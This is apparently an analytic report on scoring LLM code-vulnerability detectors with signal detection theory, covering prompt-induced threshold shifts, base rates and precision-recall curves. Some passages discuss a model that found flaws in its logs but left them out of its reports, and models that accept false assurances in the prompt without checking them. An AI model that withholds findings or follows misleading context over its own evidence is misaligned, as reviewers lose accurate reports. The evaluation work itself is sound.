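| Strict | Old | 60 | 20 | 75% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Strict | New | 36 | 3 | 92% | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| Neutral | Old | 71 | 29 | 71% | 1.11 | 0.00 |
| Neutral | New | 74 | 20 | 79% | 1.48 | 0.10 |
| Report everything | Old | 83 | 44 | 65% | 1.11 | −0.40 |
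| Report everything | New | 89 | 40 | 69% | 1.48 | −0.49 |

The new model has a higher d′ than the old one under every prompt. An evaluator who used only the strict prompt might well conclude that the new model was worse, because its hit rate under that prompt is 36%, compared with 60% for the old model. Switching from the neutral to the strict prompt raises c by 0.29 in the old model and by 1.02 in the new one. The difference between these shifts, 0.73, measures how much more literally the new model follows the strict wording.

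Other explanations for the lower hit rate predict different results.

| Why the new model reports fewer flaws under the strict prompt | Skill (d′) | Threshold (c) | Investigation logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It obeys strict wording more closely | At least the old model's under every prompt | Rises much more than the old model's when the prompt becomes strict | Contain flaws that the model found and left out, mainly under the strict prompt |
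| It is more reluctant in general | About the old model's under every prompt | Higher than the old model's by a similar amount under every prompt | Contain flaws that the model found and left out, under every prompt |
| It is less skilled | Below the old model's under every prompt | May be unchanged | Contain fewer real flaws under every prompt |
| Strict wording makes it search less | Falls only under the strict prompt | May rise as well | Show less investigation under the strict prompt |

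General reluctance can come from training. Cacioli found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, mainly shifted the threshold in small models and hardly changed their skill.

With 100 functions of each kind, the evaluator could detect the 0.73 difference between the threshold shifts, because its margin of error is about ±0.43 if the errors are independent. The skill gap under the neutral prompt is 0.38 ± 0.53, so the same test could not show that the new model is more skilled. A reliable test of that gap would need about 400 functions of each kind, by the formula given earlier.

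Unequal curves can make a prompt appear to change skill. If the slope is 0.8 instead of 1, the new model's d′ will be about 0.33 higher under the strict prompt than under the report-everything prompt, even if the curves don't move. To check for this, the evaluator can trace an ROC curve from the confidence grades in the report-everything run. If the strict prompt's operating point lies clearly below that ROC curve, the prompt has reduced the model's skill.

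An instruction about severity needs separate scoring because it changes which reports are correct. If 40 of the 100 vulnerable functions have only minor flaws, a perfect model told to "only report high-severity issues" will flag the other 60. Its hit rate will be 60% if the test counts all 100. The evaluator should either test only severe flaws or calculate a hit rate for each severity level, using ratings that experts assigned beforehand. With the models' own ratings, a model that rated bugs as less severe would seem to miss more of the severe ones.

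### Looking for flaws that the model found and left out

In Anthropic's account, the model finds the bugs before it discards them. The rates alone can't test this, so the evaluator has to save the model's reasoning, notes and tool calls. A reader who doesn't know which model or prompt produced a log then marks whether it identifies the documented flaw. In the hypothetical example, the new model doesn't report 64 flaws under the strict prompt. If 40 of those 64 logs describe the flaw correctly, the model found 76 flaws and reported 36 of them.

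The reader should mark the logs for safe functions in the same way, because a model that lists ten possible problems in every function will often mention the right one without having recognised it. If the model discards suspicions far more often in safe functions than in vulnerable ones, it can tell the two apart, but if it discards them at the same rate in both, it is choosing at random which guesses to report. If the harness lets the model abstain, the reader also has to distinguish an abstention from a verdict that the code is safe.

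Logs are better evidence that a model found a flaw than that it didn't. As *Trusting the Tool* notes, a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer. A model may notice a flaw without writing about it, so a log that doesn't mention the flaw doesn't show that the model missed it.

### The same code with different surrounding text

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models both versions of 435 PrimeVul pairs and changed only the text around the code. Each prompt varied the code author's reputation, the framing of the task, or the reported result of an earlier check. Each of these had two wordings, and each wording had a reassuring and an alarming form. The researchers also ran a neutral prompt.

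The framing prompts come closest to asking for more or less caution. The gain-framing prompt said that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays from false alarms, and the loss-framing prompt said that missing vulnerable code can lead to a security breach. GPT 5.2's hit rate rose from 69.1% with gain framing to 90.5% with loss framing (21.5 percentage points), and its false-alarm rate rose from 67.1% to 88.7% (21.7 points).

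The table shows skill and threshold for all eight models, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | d′, gain | d′, neutral | d′, loss | c, gain | c, neutral | c, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.10 | −0.47 | −1.18 | −1.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.27 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.37 | −0.53 | −1.11 | −1.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −1.34 | −1.22 |
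| Llama 3.3 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.37 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.07 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.08 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

All eight models had a lower threshold with loss framing than with gain framing, by an average of 0.83. Skill rose in four models and fell in four, with an average change of −0.01. If the errors are independent, none of these changes exceeds its margin of error. Most of the threshold shift came from gain framing, which lowered hit rates by an average of 25 points compared with the neutral prompt. Loss framing left hit rates almost unchanged, perhaps because a model that looks for vulnerabilities already treats missing one as a serious error.

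Across all 48 combinations of model, type of context and wording, Shahriar and colleagues found that false-alarm rates changed by 0.994 points for each one-point change in hit rates, with a 95% range of 0.92 to 1.07. They compare the context to a volume knob that controls how much code a model flags. The models' explanations support this comparison. When the prompt attributed the code to a senior security engineer, GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions that it had passed both under the neutral prompt and when the code was attributed to a junior developer. Its explanation identified the actual flaw in only two of the nine and was clearly wrong in five.

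However, equal changes in the two rates are not a reliable sign of constant skill. If d′ stays at 2, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations above the centre of the safe curve lowers the hit rate by 38 points but the false-alarm rate by only 6. The tested models' rates moved together largely because the models had almost no skill to begin with. Evaluators testing more capable models should compare d′ values or whole curves.

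The models' skill was also so low that if a prompt halved GPT 5.2's d′ from 0.21 to 0.10, a test with 435 pairs could not detect the drop. The models saw each function alone and could write at most ten words of explanation, so the study can't show whether a cautious prompt makes a model search less.

Framing may also change skill in some models when compared with the neutral prompt. Four of the 16 differences in d′ between a framed prompt and the neutral one exceed their margins of error, and chance alone would produce about one. Gemini's skill was lower with gain framing, Claude's was lower with loss framing, and Mistral's was higher with both. These changes have no consistent direction, and the changes in threshold are much larger.

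A prompt can also shift a model's threshold in an unexpected direction. Six models flagged more functions when told that an automated analysis had marked the code as vulnerable than when told it had marked the code as safe. GPT 5.2 and Mistral flagged fewer. GPT 5.2 had a hit rate of 81% when told the code was marked vulnerable and 90% when told it was marked safe. A prompt meant to make a model less strict can have the opposite effect, so an evaluator has to calculate c for each model.

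### Prompts and refusals

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models on refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones. They wrote 72 system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's message). The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification, with three levels of clarity per priority and three wordings per level. The models had real skill at the task, with an average d′ of about 2.4, so d′ had room to fall if a prompt damaged that skill.

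They measured the effects with partial η², the share of the variation that a factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain. Whether the prompt prioritized refusing or answering had a partial η² of 0.286 for the threshold and 0.080 for skill. The prompt's clarity had a partial η² of 0.188 for the threshold and 0.014 for skill, and its effect on skill was not statistically significant. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt prioritized refusing than when it prioritized answering.

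The gap between 0.286 and 0.080 makes the effect on skill look smaller than it was. The largest difference between two priorities was 0.25 in c (0.553 against 0.302) and 0.21 in d′ (2.46 against 2.25). A shift of a given size explains more of the variation in c than in d′, partly because c has half the standard error. The threshold effect is still larger in practice, because a change of 0.25 in c moves both z(H) and z(F) by 0.25, while a change of 0.21 in d′ at a fixed c moves each by only about 0.1.

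The results for prompt clarity are easier to interpret. The value of c fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.44 with explicit prompts and 0.36 with explicit prompts that included a rule for uncertain cases. The corresponding d′ values were 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. More precise wording therefore lowered the models' thresholds without a measurable loss of skill, which supports Anthropic's advice to state a concrete threshold.

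Refusing a request is a different task from finding a bug, and the labels are imperfect. The small model Llama-3.1-8B sorted the responses into six categories, and a person who checked 105 responses from the three frontier models agreed with the final label on 69% of them. Because the frontier models answered so few requests, Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis without them, and then with the same 28 requests for all 13 models. Both times, the prompt's priority affected the threshold more than it affected skill, with partial η² values of 0.360 against 0.063 without the frontier models and 0.215 against 0.060 with the same 28 requests.

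*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) is a good example of how to publish results from a crossed design. It measures how often models give in when a user disputes their answer, counting a concession as a hit if the user is right and as a false alarm if the user is wrong. It reports both rates, d′ and c, each with a 95% range, for every model, system prompt and type of pressure. Across four types of pressure, GPT-6 Luna Pro's d′ stayed between 1.58 and 1.72 while its c ranged from −0.07 to 1.08, which shows that the types differ mainly in how easily the model gives in.

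A fifth type, which the study calls neutral, doesn't fit. The model's d′ was only 0.69, with a range of 0.12 to 1.30. It conceded in 4.8% of cases when the user was right and 0.7% when the user was wrong, so the estimate depends on very few concessions. Without the published range, a reader could easily have mistaken the 0.69 for a precise measurement of lower skill.

### When models check a claim and when they trust it

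The prompts in these studies told the models about goals, authors or earlier verdicts. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao instead gave models specific claims about the code, which a model can check by reading it. They wrote a static analyser that lists the risky operations in a function, such as reading from an array, and notes which checks protect each one and which are missing. They gave the models true notes, false notes or no notes. The study covers 916 PrimeVul pairs, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

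Liu and Gao paired vulnerable functions with false assurances that a missing check was present. One note said that an earlier line made sure an array index was not negative, when that line only returned an error code. They paired repaired functions with false alarms, which said that the check added by the repair was missing. They compared each kind of false note with true notes about the same operations, so that the presence of a note alone could not explain the result.

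If notes only changed how willing a model was to flag code, false assurances should reduce flagging and false alarms should increase it by a similar amount. False assurances lowered the hit rate of DeepSeek's flash model without reasoning from 75% with true notes to 64%, and lowered the hit rates of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 by 19 percentage points. But false alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy on repaired functions in any of the 11 configurations. The DeepSeek model correctly passed 79% of repaired functions with false alarms, compared with 67% with true notes.

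Liu and Gao calculate an asymmetry score as the shift towards "safe" that false assurances cause minus the shift towards "vulnerable" that false alarms cause. A score of zero means models follow both equally. They developed the score on four configurations, then recorded their hypothesis and analysis plan before testing seven new models. The new models averaged +0.16, with a 95% range of +0.10 to +0.24. False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11, while false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06.

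The models' answers suggest why. The DeepSeek model disputed the false alarms in 80% of its answers but the false assurances in only 28%. When a note said that a check was missing, the model usually looked for the check and found it. When a note said that a check was present, the model more often repeated the claim and moved on to other parts of the code. It was able to check the assurances, though. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim in a separate step, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

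That comparison is imperfect because disproving an assurance may be harder than disproving an alarm. The model can disprove an alarm by finding a check, but to disprove an assurance it must establish that no check exists anywhere on the relevant path. The model refuted every false claim about the repaired version in 48 of 57 pairs, but did so for the vulnerable version in only 36. Some of that gap may come from the difference in difficulty rather than from where the model looked.

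### Where the two-number account falls short

An evaluator who calculated only d′ and c from the DeepSeek model's results would miss the asymmetry. The values below are calculated from the published accuracies, counting errors on vulnerable functions as false assurances and errors on repaired functions as false alarms.

| Notes | Vulnerable functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged | d′ | c |
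|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 75% | 33% | 1.11 | −0.12 |
| False | 64% | 21% | 1.16 | 0.22 |

The model flagged fewer vulnerable functions because it believed the false assurances, and fewer repaired ones because it investigated the alarms and found them wrong. These effects happened to lower both rates by similar amounts, so skill appears unchanged and the threshold appears to have risen, as if the false notes had made the model more cautious. The numbers describe the rates correctly but don't show why they fell.

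Signal detection theory can account for this result if a note changes the evidence as well as the threshold. A false assurance moves a vulnerable function towards the harmless end of the line, and a false alarm that prompts a search can move a repaired function in the same direction. The simple version of the theory treats the evidence as fixed before the decision, but a prompt can influence which parts of the code a model examines, and therefore what evidence it gathers.

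General instructions and framing mostly change the reporting threshold, as Shahriar and colleagues found on code and Gupta and Tanwisuth found on refusals. Specific claims about the code can also change what the model examines, so an evaluator shouldn't treat them as a way to adjust only the threshold. An evaluator comparing strict and lenient prompts should give the model the same facts about the code in each, including any output from other tools.

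Extra reasoning doesn't fit firmly in either group. Without any notes, DeepSeek's flash model caught 45% of the vulnerable functions without reasoning first and 78% with it. The published rates imply that false alarms rose from about 27% to 60%. On these figures, d′ hardly changed, from 0.49 to 0.52, while c fell from 0.37 to −0.51. In CodeRabbit's test, by contrast, less reasoning lowered both the share of issues caught and precision. Liu and Gao ran the reasoning at low effort on single functions, where the model had little more to look up.

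Anthropic's explanation for Opus 4.8 is plausible because "be conservative" contains no claim about the code. But the models in these studies judged single functions or requests, while a model reviewing a large project decides which files to open and when to stop. A cautious prompt could lower its skill by making it stop sooner, which the crossed experiment and the logs are meant to detect. None of the published tests runs an old and a new model, each with strict and lenient prompts, on both vulnerable and safe code.

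Anyone who runs that experiment should choose the prompt wording on one set of functions and measure its effect on another. Liu and Gao tried several ways of making models check assurances. The best one, which presented each assurance as a claim to verify, raised the hit rate under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the functions used to select it. On new functions the hit rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. They then developed a method in which a separate call checks each note and the model is shown which ones the code contradicts. In a single test on 300 unseen pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's hit rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, and accuracy with true notes stayed the same.

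## Allowing for how rare vulnerabilities are

Most of the tests described so far contain as many vulnerable functions as safe ones. Real projects contain far more safe functions than vulnerable ones, so a model that keeps the same hit rate and false-alarm rate will have much lower precision there. An evaluator who knows the two rates can calculate how much the precision will fall.

### From two rates to precision

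Suppose a share p of the functions that a model examines is vulnerable. With a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F, hits make up pH of all functions and false alarms make up (1 − p)F, so:

precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

This calculation applies Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence changes the probability that something is true. The table applies the rule to a model that examines 10,000 functions with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

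| Base rate | Vulnerable functions | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 3,500 | 250 | 93% |
| 1% | 100 | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7 | 500 | 1.4% |

The model's skill and threshold are the same in every row, with a d′ of 2.17 and a c of 0.56. Only the base rate differs. Rearranging the formula gives the false-alarm rate that a team needs for the precision it wants:

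F = H × [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision]

At a base rate of 1%, a model that catches 70% of the flaws needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.7% for half of its reports to be right, and 0.08% for nine in ten. Raising the threshold makes a larger share of reports correct, but the model misses many more flaws. With equal-width bell curves and a d′ of 2.17, the model would reach 50% precision only at a threshold strict enough to miss 73% of the flaws. To keep its 70% hit rate at that precision, it would need a d′ of about 3.

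*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that watches computers for break-ins. Its example is a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Catching only 70% of them at that false-alarm rate would lower precision to 58%, while catching them all with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would lower it to about 2%. When break-ins are this rare, precision depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the hit rate. The paper also cites research on power stations and factories, which suggests that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

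A low base rate also makes the lack of a flag look like stronger evidence of safety than it is. In the second row of the table, 99.7% of the functions that the model leaves unflagged are safe, but even for a program that never flags anything, the figure would be 99.0%.

### Restating a benchmark's precision for real code

A published precision is often enough for this calculation, even without the two rates behind it. Expressed as odds, meaning the number of true reports for each false one, precision depends on the base rate and on the ratio of H to F:

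precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × (H / F)

On a balanced set, p/(1 − p) is 1. At a base rate of 1% it is 1/99, so the evaluator divides the balanced set's odds of true to false reports by 99. Model C from the earlier example had 60 hits and 10 false alarms, or six true reports for each false one. Dividing by 99 gives odds of 0.061, or a precision of 5.7%. Model B's precision falls from 78% to 3.5%, and Model A's from 67% to 2.0%. The models' ranking by precision stays the same because the change in base rate multiplies all their odds by the same factor. If the original test set was unbalanced, the evaluator first divides the published odds by that set's p/(1 − p).

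The conversion works only if the model flags the same share of safe functions in the real project as in the test. StarCoder2's results on PrimeVul show how badly this assumption can fail. If 1% of functions are vulnerable, its rates on the paired test predict a precision of 1.1%, while its rates on the larger test, which contains mostly ordinary safe functions, predict about 17%.

A real project contains both ordinary safe functions and safe functions that closely resemble vulnerable ones, so a model's false-alarm rate there is a weighted average of its rates on the two kinds. Suppose a model flags 1% of the ordinary functions and 40% of the lookalikes. If 5% of a project's safe functions are lookalikes, the false-alarm rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%, and the lookalikes cause about two thirds of the false alarms. An evaluator can estimate this rate by drawing safe functions at random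 from the project the model will examine and having experts check the ones it flags.

Filtering the code first changes both the base rate and which safe functions the model sees. If a quick scan passes on 90% of the vulnerable functions and 10% of the safe ones, it raises the base rate from 1% to 8.3%. But the safe functions that remain are the most suspicious ones, so the model will probably flag a larger share of them than it did of the safe functions in a test with ordinary code. The hit rate can change too, for instance if the flaws in the test were simpler or better known than those in the project.

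The base rate is usually a guess, since nobody has a complete list of a real project's vulnerabilities. It also depends on whether it is measured per file or per function, because a file that contains 50 functions is more likely to contain a flaw than any one of them. When false alarms greatly outnumber hits, halving the base rate roughly halves precision, so an evaluator should publish precision for several plausible base rates.

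### False warnings in 24 real projects

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, measured precision directly on 24 open-source projects and modules totalling about 25 million lines of code. They ran two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also ran five specialised tools built around language models and four traditional analysers. Each tool searched a project for one type of flaw, such as memory that a program uses after releasing it.

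They report the false-discovery rate, which is the share of warnings that are false, or one minus precision. It is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe code that is flagged, but the two can differ greatly. Claude Code's 103 false warnings were 79% of its warnings but involved only a tiny part of the safe code.

In a separate test, the tools searched for 265 known flaws. The table adds up the published results for the two agents.

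| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws found (of 265) | 165 (62%) | 192 (72%) |
| Warnings in that test | 355 | 626 |
| Warnings on the 24 real projects | 44 | 131 |
| True warnings | 35 | 28 |
| False warnings | 9 | 103 |
| False-discovery rate | 20% | 79% |

Claude Code found more of the known flaws than Codex but also raised more warnings, which a lower threshold alone could explain. A difference in threshold can't explain the result on the real projects, where Codex raised a third as many warnings but slightly more true ones. The difference in true warnings (35 for Codex, 28 for Claude Code) could be chance, but the difference in false warnings (9 for Codex, 103 for Claude Code) is far too large for that. If the two agents caught about the same number of flaws there, Codex was better at telling flaws from harmless code.

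The labels need some caution because Li, Jiang and their colleagues had Codex itself judge whether each warning was true. They checked 621 of these judgements by hand and found 94% correct. For each tool and project, they checked up to five warnings that Codex had called true and up to five it had called false, which was enough to cover all 44 of Codex's own warnings. Codex's lead is therefore less likely to come from judging its own warnings too leniently.

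Li, Jiang and colleagues suggest that Codex did better because it investigated more, with 32 tool calls per warning against Claude Code's 21. But Codex made fewer calls in total, 1,415 against 2,702. Its number per warning is higher mainly because it raised so few warnings, so this is weak evidence that Codex investigated more carefully.

The specialised tools had false-discovery rates of 79% to 100%, depending on the tool, language model and programming language. The traditional analyser CodeQL had rates of 86% on C and C++ projects and 77% on Java. It raised 6,345 of its warnings on one multimedia project, gpac, and 4,827 of those flagged the lack of a check for missing data. The project's developers leave out this check because the functions they call guarantee that the data will be there. A benchmark with few such functions would have led to a much higher estimate of CodeQL's precision.

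Claude Code's precision fell from 31% on known flaws to 21% on real projects, while Codex's rose from 46% to 80%. The test on known flaws counted a real but undocumented flaw as a false warning, whereas the test on real projects counted it as a true one. A change in base rate is therefore only one possible reason for a difference in precision.

### Precision-recall curves

An evaluator with graded answers can plot precision against the hit rate at every threshold, which gives a precision-recall curve. The table does this for Model A's grades from the earlier example, first on a balanced set and then at a base rate of 1%.

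| Lowest grade treated as flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 50% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 4% | 87% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 51% | 14% | 78% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 67% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 95% | 70% | 58% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.0% |

The ROC curve is the same in both cases, with an AUC of 0.77, but the precision-recall curve drops sharply when vulnerable functions are rare. Researchers disagree about whether this sensitivity to rarity makes the precision-recall curve a better way to evaluate a model.

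Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, argue that ROC plots can mislead when positive items, such as vulnerable functions, are rare. A large increase in the number of false alarms then barely changes the false-alarm rate, so two models can look similar on an ROC plot even though one would give its users far more false reports. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, make the related point that people tend to misread a high correct-rejection rate as a sign that a model's positive reports are reliable. For example, if a model passes 95% of safe code and the base rate of vulnerabilities is 1%, only 12% of its reports may be right.

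A model's ROC curve and precision-recall curve contain the same information once the base rate is fixed. Davis and Goadrich proved that one model's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve is too. The choice of plot can therefore affect which model ranks higher only when the curves cross.

In that case, the model with the larger area under one curve can have a much smaller area under the other. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positive and 2,000 negative items. The first model puts more than half of the positive items near the top of its list and ranks the rest poorly, while the second ranks all the positive items moderately well. The second has the higher AUC, 0.875 against 0.813, but its precision-recall area is only 0.038, against 0.514 for the first. The first would be much more useful to a maintainer who reads only the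 top of the list.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that the precision-recall area is generally the better measure when positives are rare. They place the threshold at each positive item's score in turn and write both areas as averages over those thresholds:

AUC = 1 − average of F

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (F / share of all items flagged)

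The second formula divides each false-alarm rate by the share of items that the model flags at that threshold. At a strict threshold this share is small, so a false alarm near the top of the list lowers the precision-recall area a lot. McDermott and colleagues proved that swapping two neighbouring items that are in the wrong order raises the AUC by the same amount wherever they are, but raises the precision-recall area more when they are near the top. Which measure is better therefore depends on where in the list mistakes matter to the user, and can't be decided from the rarity of vulnerabilities alone.

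They recommend the AUC for general comparisons and for uses where misses do serious harm, because the flaws most likely to be missed are far down the list. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are the main problem and users act only on the top results. They also warn that the precision-recall area favours groups in which positives are more common. In one simulation, 5% of the items in one group were positive, compared with 1% in another. Choosing changes by their effect on the precision-recall area improved the ranking within the first group and worsened it within the second. The same could happen in a project where memory flaws are common and login flaws are rare.

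McDermott and colleagues searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim they reject, 167 of them without a citation. The source cited most often was Davis and Goadrich, who argued for using the curve but not for the area beneath it. In *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, Flach and Kull accept precision-recall analysis for tasks in which correct rejections have no value, but propose a corrected form of the curve.

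The precision-recall curve is useful to people who will have to read the reports, provided the evaluator states the base rate. The area under the curve is a poor measure of skill because it changes with the base rate even if the model ranks code equally well. The hit rate at a fixed low false-alarm rate also focuses on the code the model ranks highest, but it doesn't depend on the base rate.

Precision-recall curves also need more care to draw than ROC curves. On an ROC plot, a straight line between two operating points is achievable, because a program could switch between them at random. Precision doesn't change linearly between the two points. In an example from Davis and Goadrich, one threshold gives 5 hits and 5 false alarms, and the next gives 10 hits and 30 false alarms. At 7 hits there would be 15 false alarms, for a precision of 32%, but a straight line on the precision-recall plot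 gives 40%. In an extreme case with a single point, drawing straight lines inflated the area under the curve from 0.031 to 0.50.

### VulnAgent-R2 on four datasets

Like precision, F1 falls when vulnerable functions become rarer. *VulnAgent-R2* (Meng, Wu and Wang, 2026) reports both F1 and AUC for one system on four datasets. The system's agents run on Qwen2.5-Coder, a 2024 model. They gather evidence from the whole project, and a "sceptic" agent looks for reasons a suspected flaw might be harmless.

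| Dataset | Vulnerable share | AUC | F1 | Best F1 with a d′ of 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 12.5% | 0.895 | 0.798 | 0.59 |
| Big-Vul | 5.8% | 0.871 | 0.739 | 0.47 |
| DiverseVul | 5.7% | 0.842 | 0.700 | 0.47 |
| PrimeVul | 3.0% | 0.781 | 0.385 | 0.38 |

From Devign to PrimeVul, F1 falls by 52% but AUC by only 13%. The last column estimates how much of the fall in F1 comes from the base rate. It shows the highest F1 that a model with a d′ of 1.78 could reach at each base rate, assuming bell curves of equal width. That d′ lies between the values implied by two thresholds on PrimeVul. The published precision of 40.2% and hit rate of 37.0% imply a false-alarm rate of 1.7% and a d′ of 1.79. A stricter threshold, with a precision of 56.1% and a hit rate of 21.4%, implies a d′ of 1.77.

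Going from Big-Vul's base rate to PrimeVul's lowers this estimate by only 0.09, while the published F1 falls by 0.35, so most of the fall must have other causes. AUC also falls, and it doesn't depend on the base rate, so the system ranked PrimeVul's functions less accurately too. PrimeVul's cleaner labels, lack of duplicates and more recent test commits make it harder to score well by recognising familiar code or reproducing errors in the labels.

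The share of vulnerable functions listed for Devign is doubtful, because nearly half of the functions in the commonly used version are vulnerable. At a base rate of 45%, a model with a d′ of 1.78 could reach an F1 of 0.80, almost exactly the published score. The base rate might then explain nearly all of the difference in F1 between Devign and PrimeVul, although it wouldn't explain the result on Big-Vul.

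The stricter threshold on PrimeVul raised precision by 16 percentage points while d′ hardly changed. By contrast, removing the sceptic agent left the hit rate at 37% but lowered precision from 40% to 33%, which implies that the false-alarm rate rose from 1.7% to 2.3%. When vulnerabilities are this rare, avoiding false alarms on even 0.6% of safe functions raises precision a lot.

An F1 score measured at one base rate does not reliably predict the score at another. *VulAgent* (2025), which describes a separate system with a similar name, reports the false-alarm rate alongside F1. From these two figures and the test's base rate, a reader can calculate the hit rate, then recalculate precision for code with a different base rate.

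### The best threshold for a given use

The base rate also affects how strict a model should be. Suppose the evidence in a function gives it a probability q of being vulnerable. Reporting it costs (1 − q) × the cost of a false alarm on average, and staying silent costs q × the cost of a miss. Reporting is therefore the cheaper choice if:

q / (1 − q) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

By Bayes' rule, q/(1 − q) equals p/(1 − p) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common this evidence is in vulnerable functions than in safe ones. The model should report a function if its likelihood ratio is above:

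β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

With bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a distance x above the midpoint between the curves is e^(d′x). The threshold c is measured from the same midpoint, so e^(d′c*) = β*, and the best threshold is:

c* = ln β* / d′

If a model has a d′ of 2, 1% of the functions are vulnerable and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, then β* is 99/20 = 4.95 and c* is ln(4.95)/2 = 0.80. At this threshold, the model catches 58% of the vulnerable functions and flags 3.6% of the safe ones, and its precision is 14%. It misses 42% of the vulnerable functions, even though a miss is worse than a false alarm, because safe functions outnumber vulnerable ones 99 to 1.

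The table shows how c* changes for a model with the same skill.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss (in false alarms) | c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | −1.50 | 99% | 69% | 59% |
| 1% | 100 | −0.01 | 84% | 16% | 5% |
| 1% | 20 | 0.80 | 58% | 3.6% | 14% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1.96 | 17% | 0.16% | 10% |

A model whose reporting threshold is best for a balanced test would report far too often in a real project, so a model that seems to report too rarely on that test may have the right threshold for its intended use.

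Better models should also report fewer functions in some settings. Suppose 1% of functions are vulnerable and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A model with a d′ of 2 should then flag about 414 of every 10,000 functions, 58 of them vulnerable. A model with a d′ of 3 should flag only about 291, 83 of them vulnerable. With both thresholds set correctly, switching from the first model to the second would reduce reports by 30% and increase the number of real flaws found by 43%.

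An evaluator who already has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate can compare costs without assuming bell curves. For 10,000 functions at the same base rate and costs, Model A would miss 20 flaws and raise 3,960 false alarms, for a total cost of 20 × 20 + 3,960 = 4,360. Model B would cost 2,386 and Model C 1,790. Reporting nothing would cost 2,000, so Models A and B would be worse than no model at their current thresholds. The very strict version of Model A would cost 1,879, even though its accuracy was only 55% and its F1 was 0.20 on the balanced test.

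In practice, the harm from missed flaws and false alarms is harder to specify. Missing a flaw that lets anyone take over a server is much worse than missing one that crashes a program, so each level of severity may need its own threshold. A false alarm wastes less time if the model supplies a working demonstration that a maintainer can run in a minute, which favours a lower threshold. False alarms may also do more harm as they accumulate, because people who stop trusting the reports will ignore the true ones too. The formula assumes that each false alarm does the same harm.

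Some teams can't estimate how much harm a missed bug or a false report would do, but they know how many reports they can read. They should rank the findings by confidence and read from the top until they reach that number, which then determines the threshold.

### Weighted F-scores and RealVuln

Some benchmarks build unequal costs into the score. A weighted F-score uses a number b to set the importance of misses:

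F_b = (1 + b²) × hits / [(1 + b²) × hits + b² × misses + false alarms]

With b = 1, this is the ordinary F1, which counts misses and false alarms equally. F2 gives a miss four times the weight of a false alarm, and F3 gives it nine times. The rule that Lipton and colleagues derived for F1 extends to these scores. To maximise F_b, a model should flag every item whose probability of being vulnerable is at least the best F_b it can reach divided by 1 + b². If its best F3 is 0.73, it should flag anything with at least a 7.3% chance of being vulnerable.

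*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) used F3 as the main score for 15 scanners. It tested them on 26 small Python projects made deliberately vulnerable for teaching or hacking contests. The projects contain 676 known vulnerabilities and 120 traps, which look suspicious but are safe.

| Scanner | Precision | Hit rate | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 38.8% | 80.9% | 52.4 | 66.5 | 73.0 |
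| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 49.8% | 60.9 | 53.7 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 49.1% | 60.1 | 53.0 | 51.0 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 92.7% | 26.3% | 41.0 | 30.7 | 28.4 |

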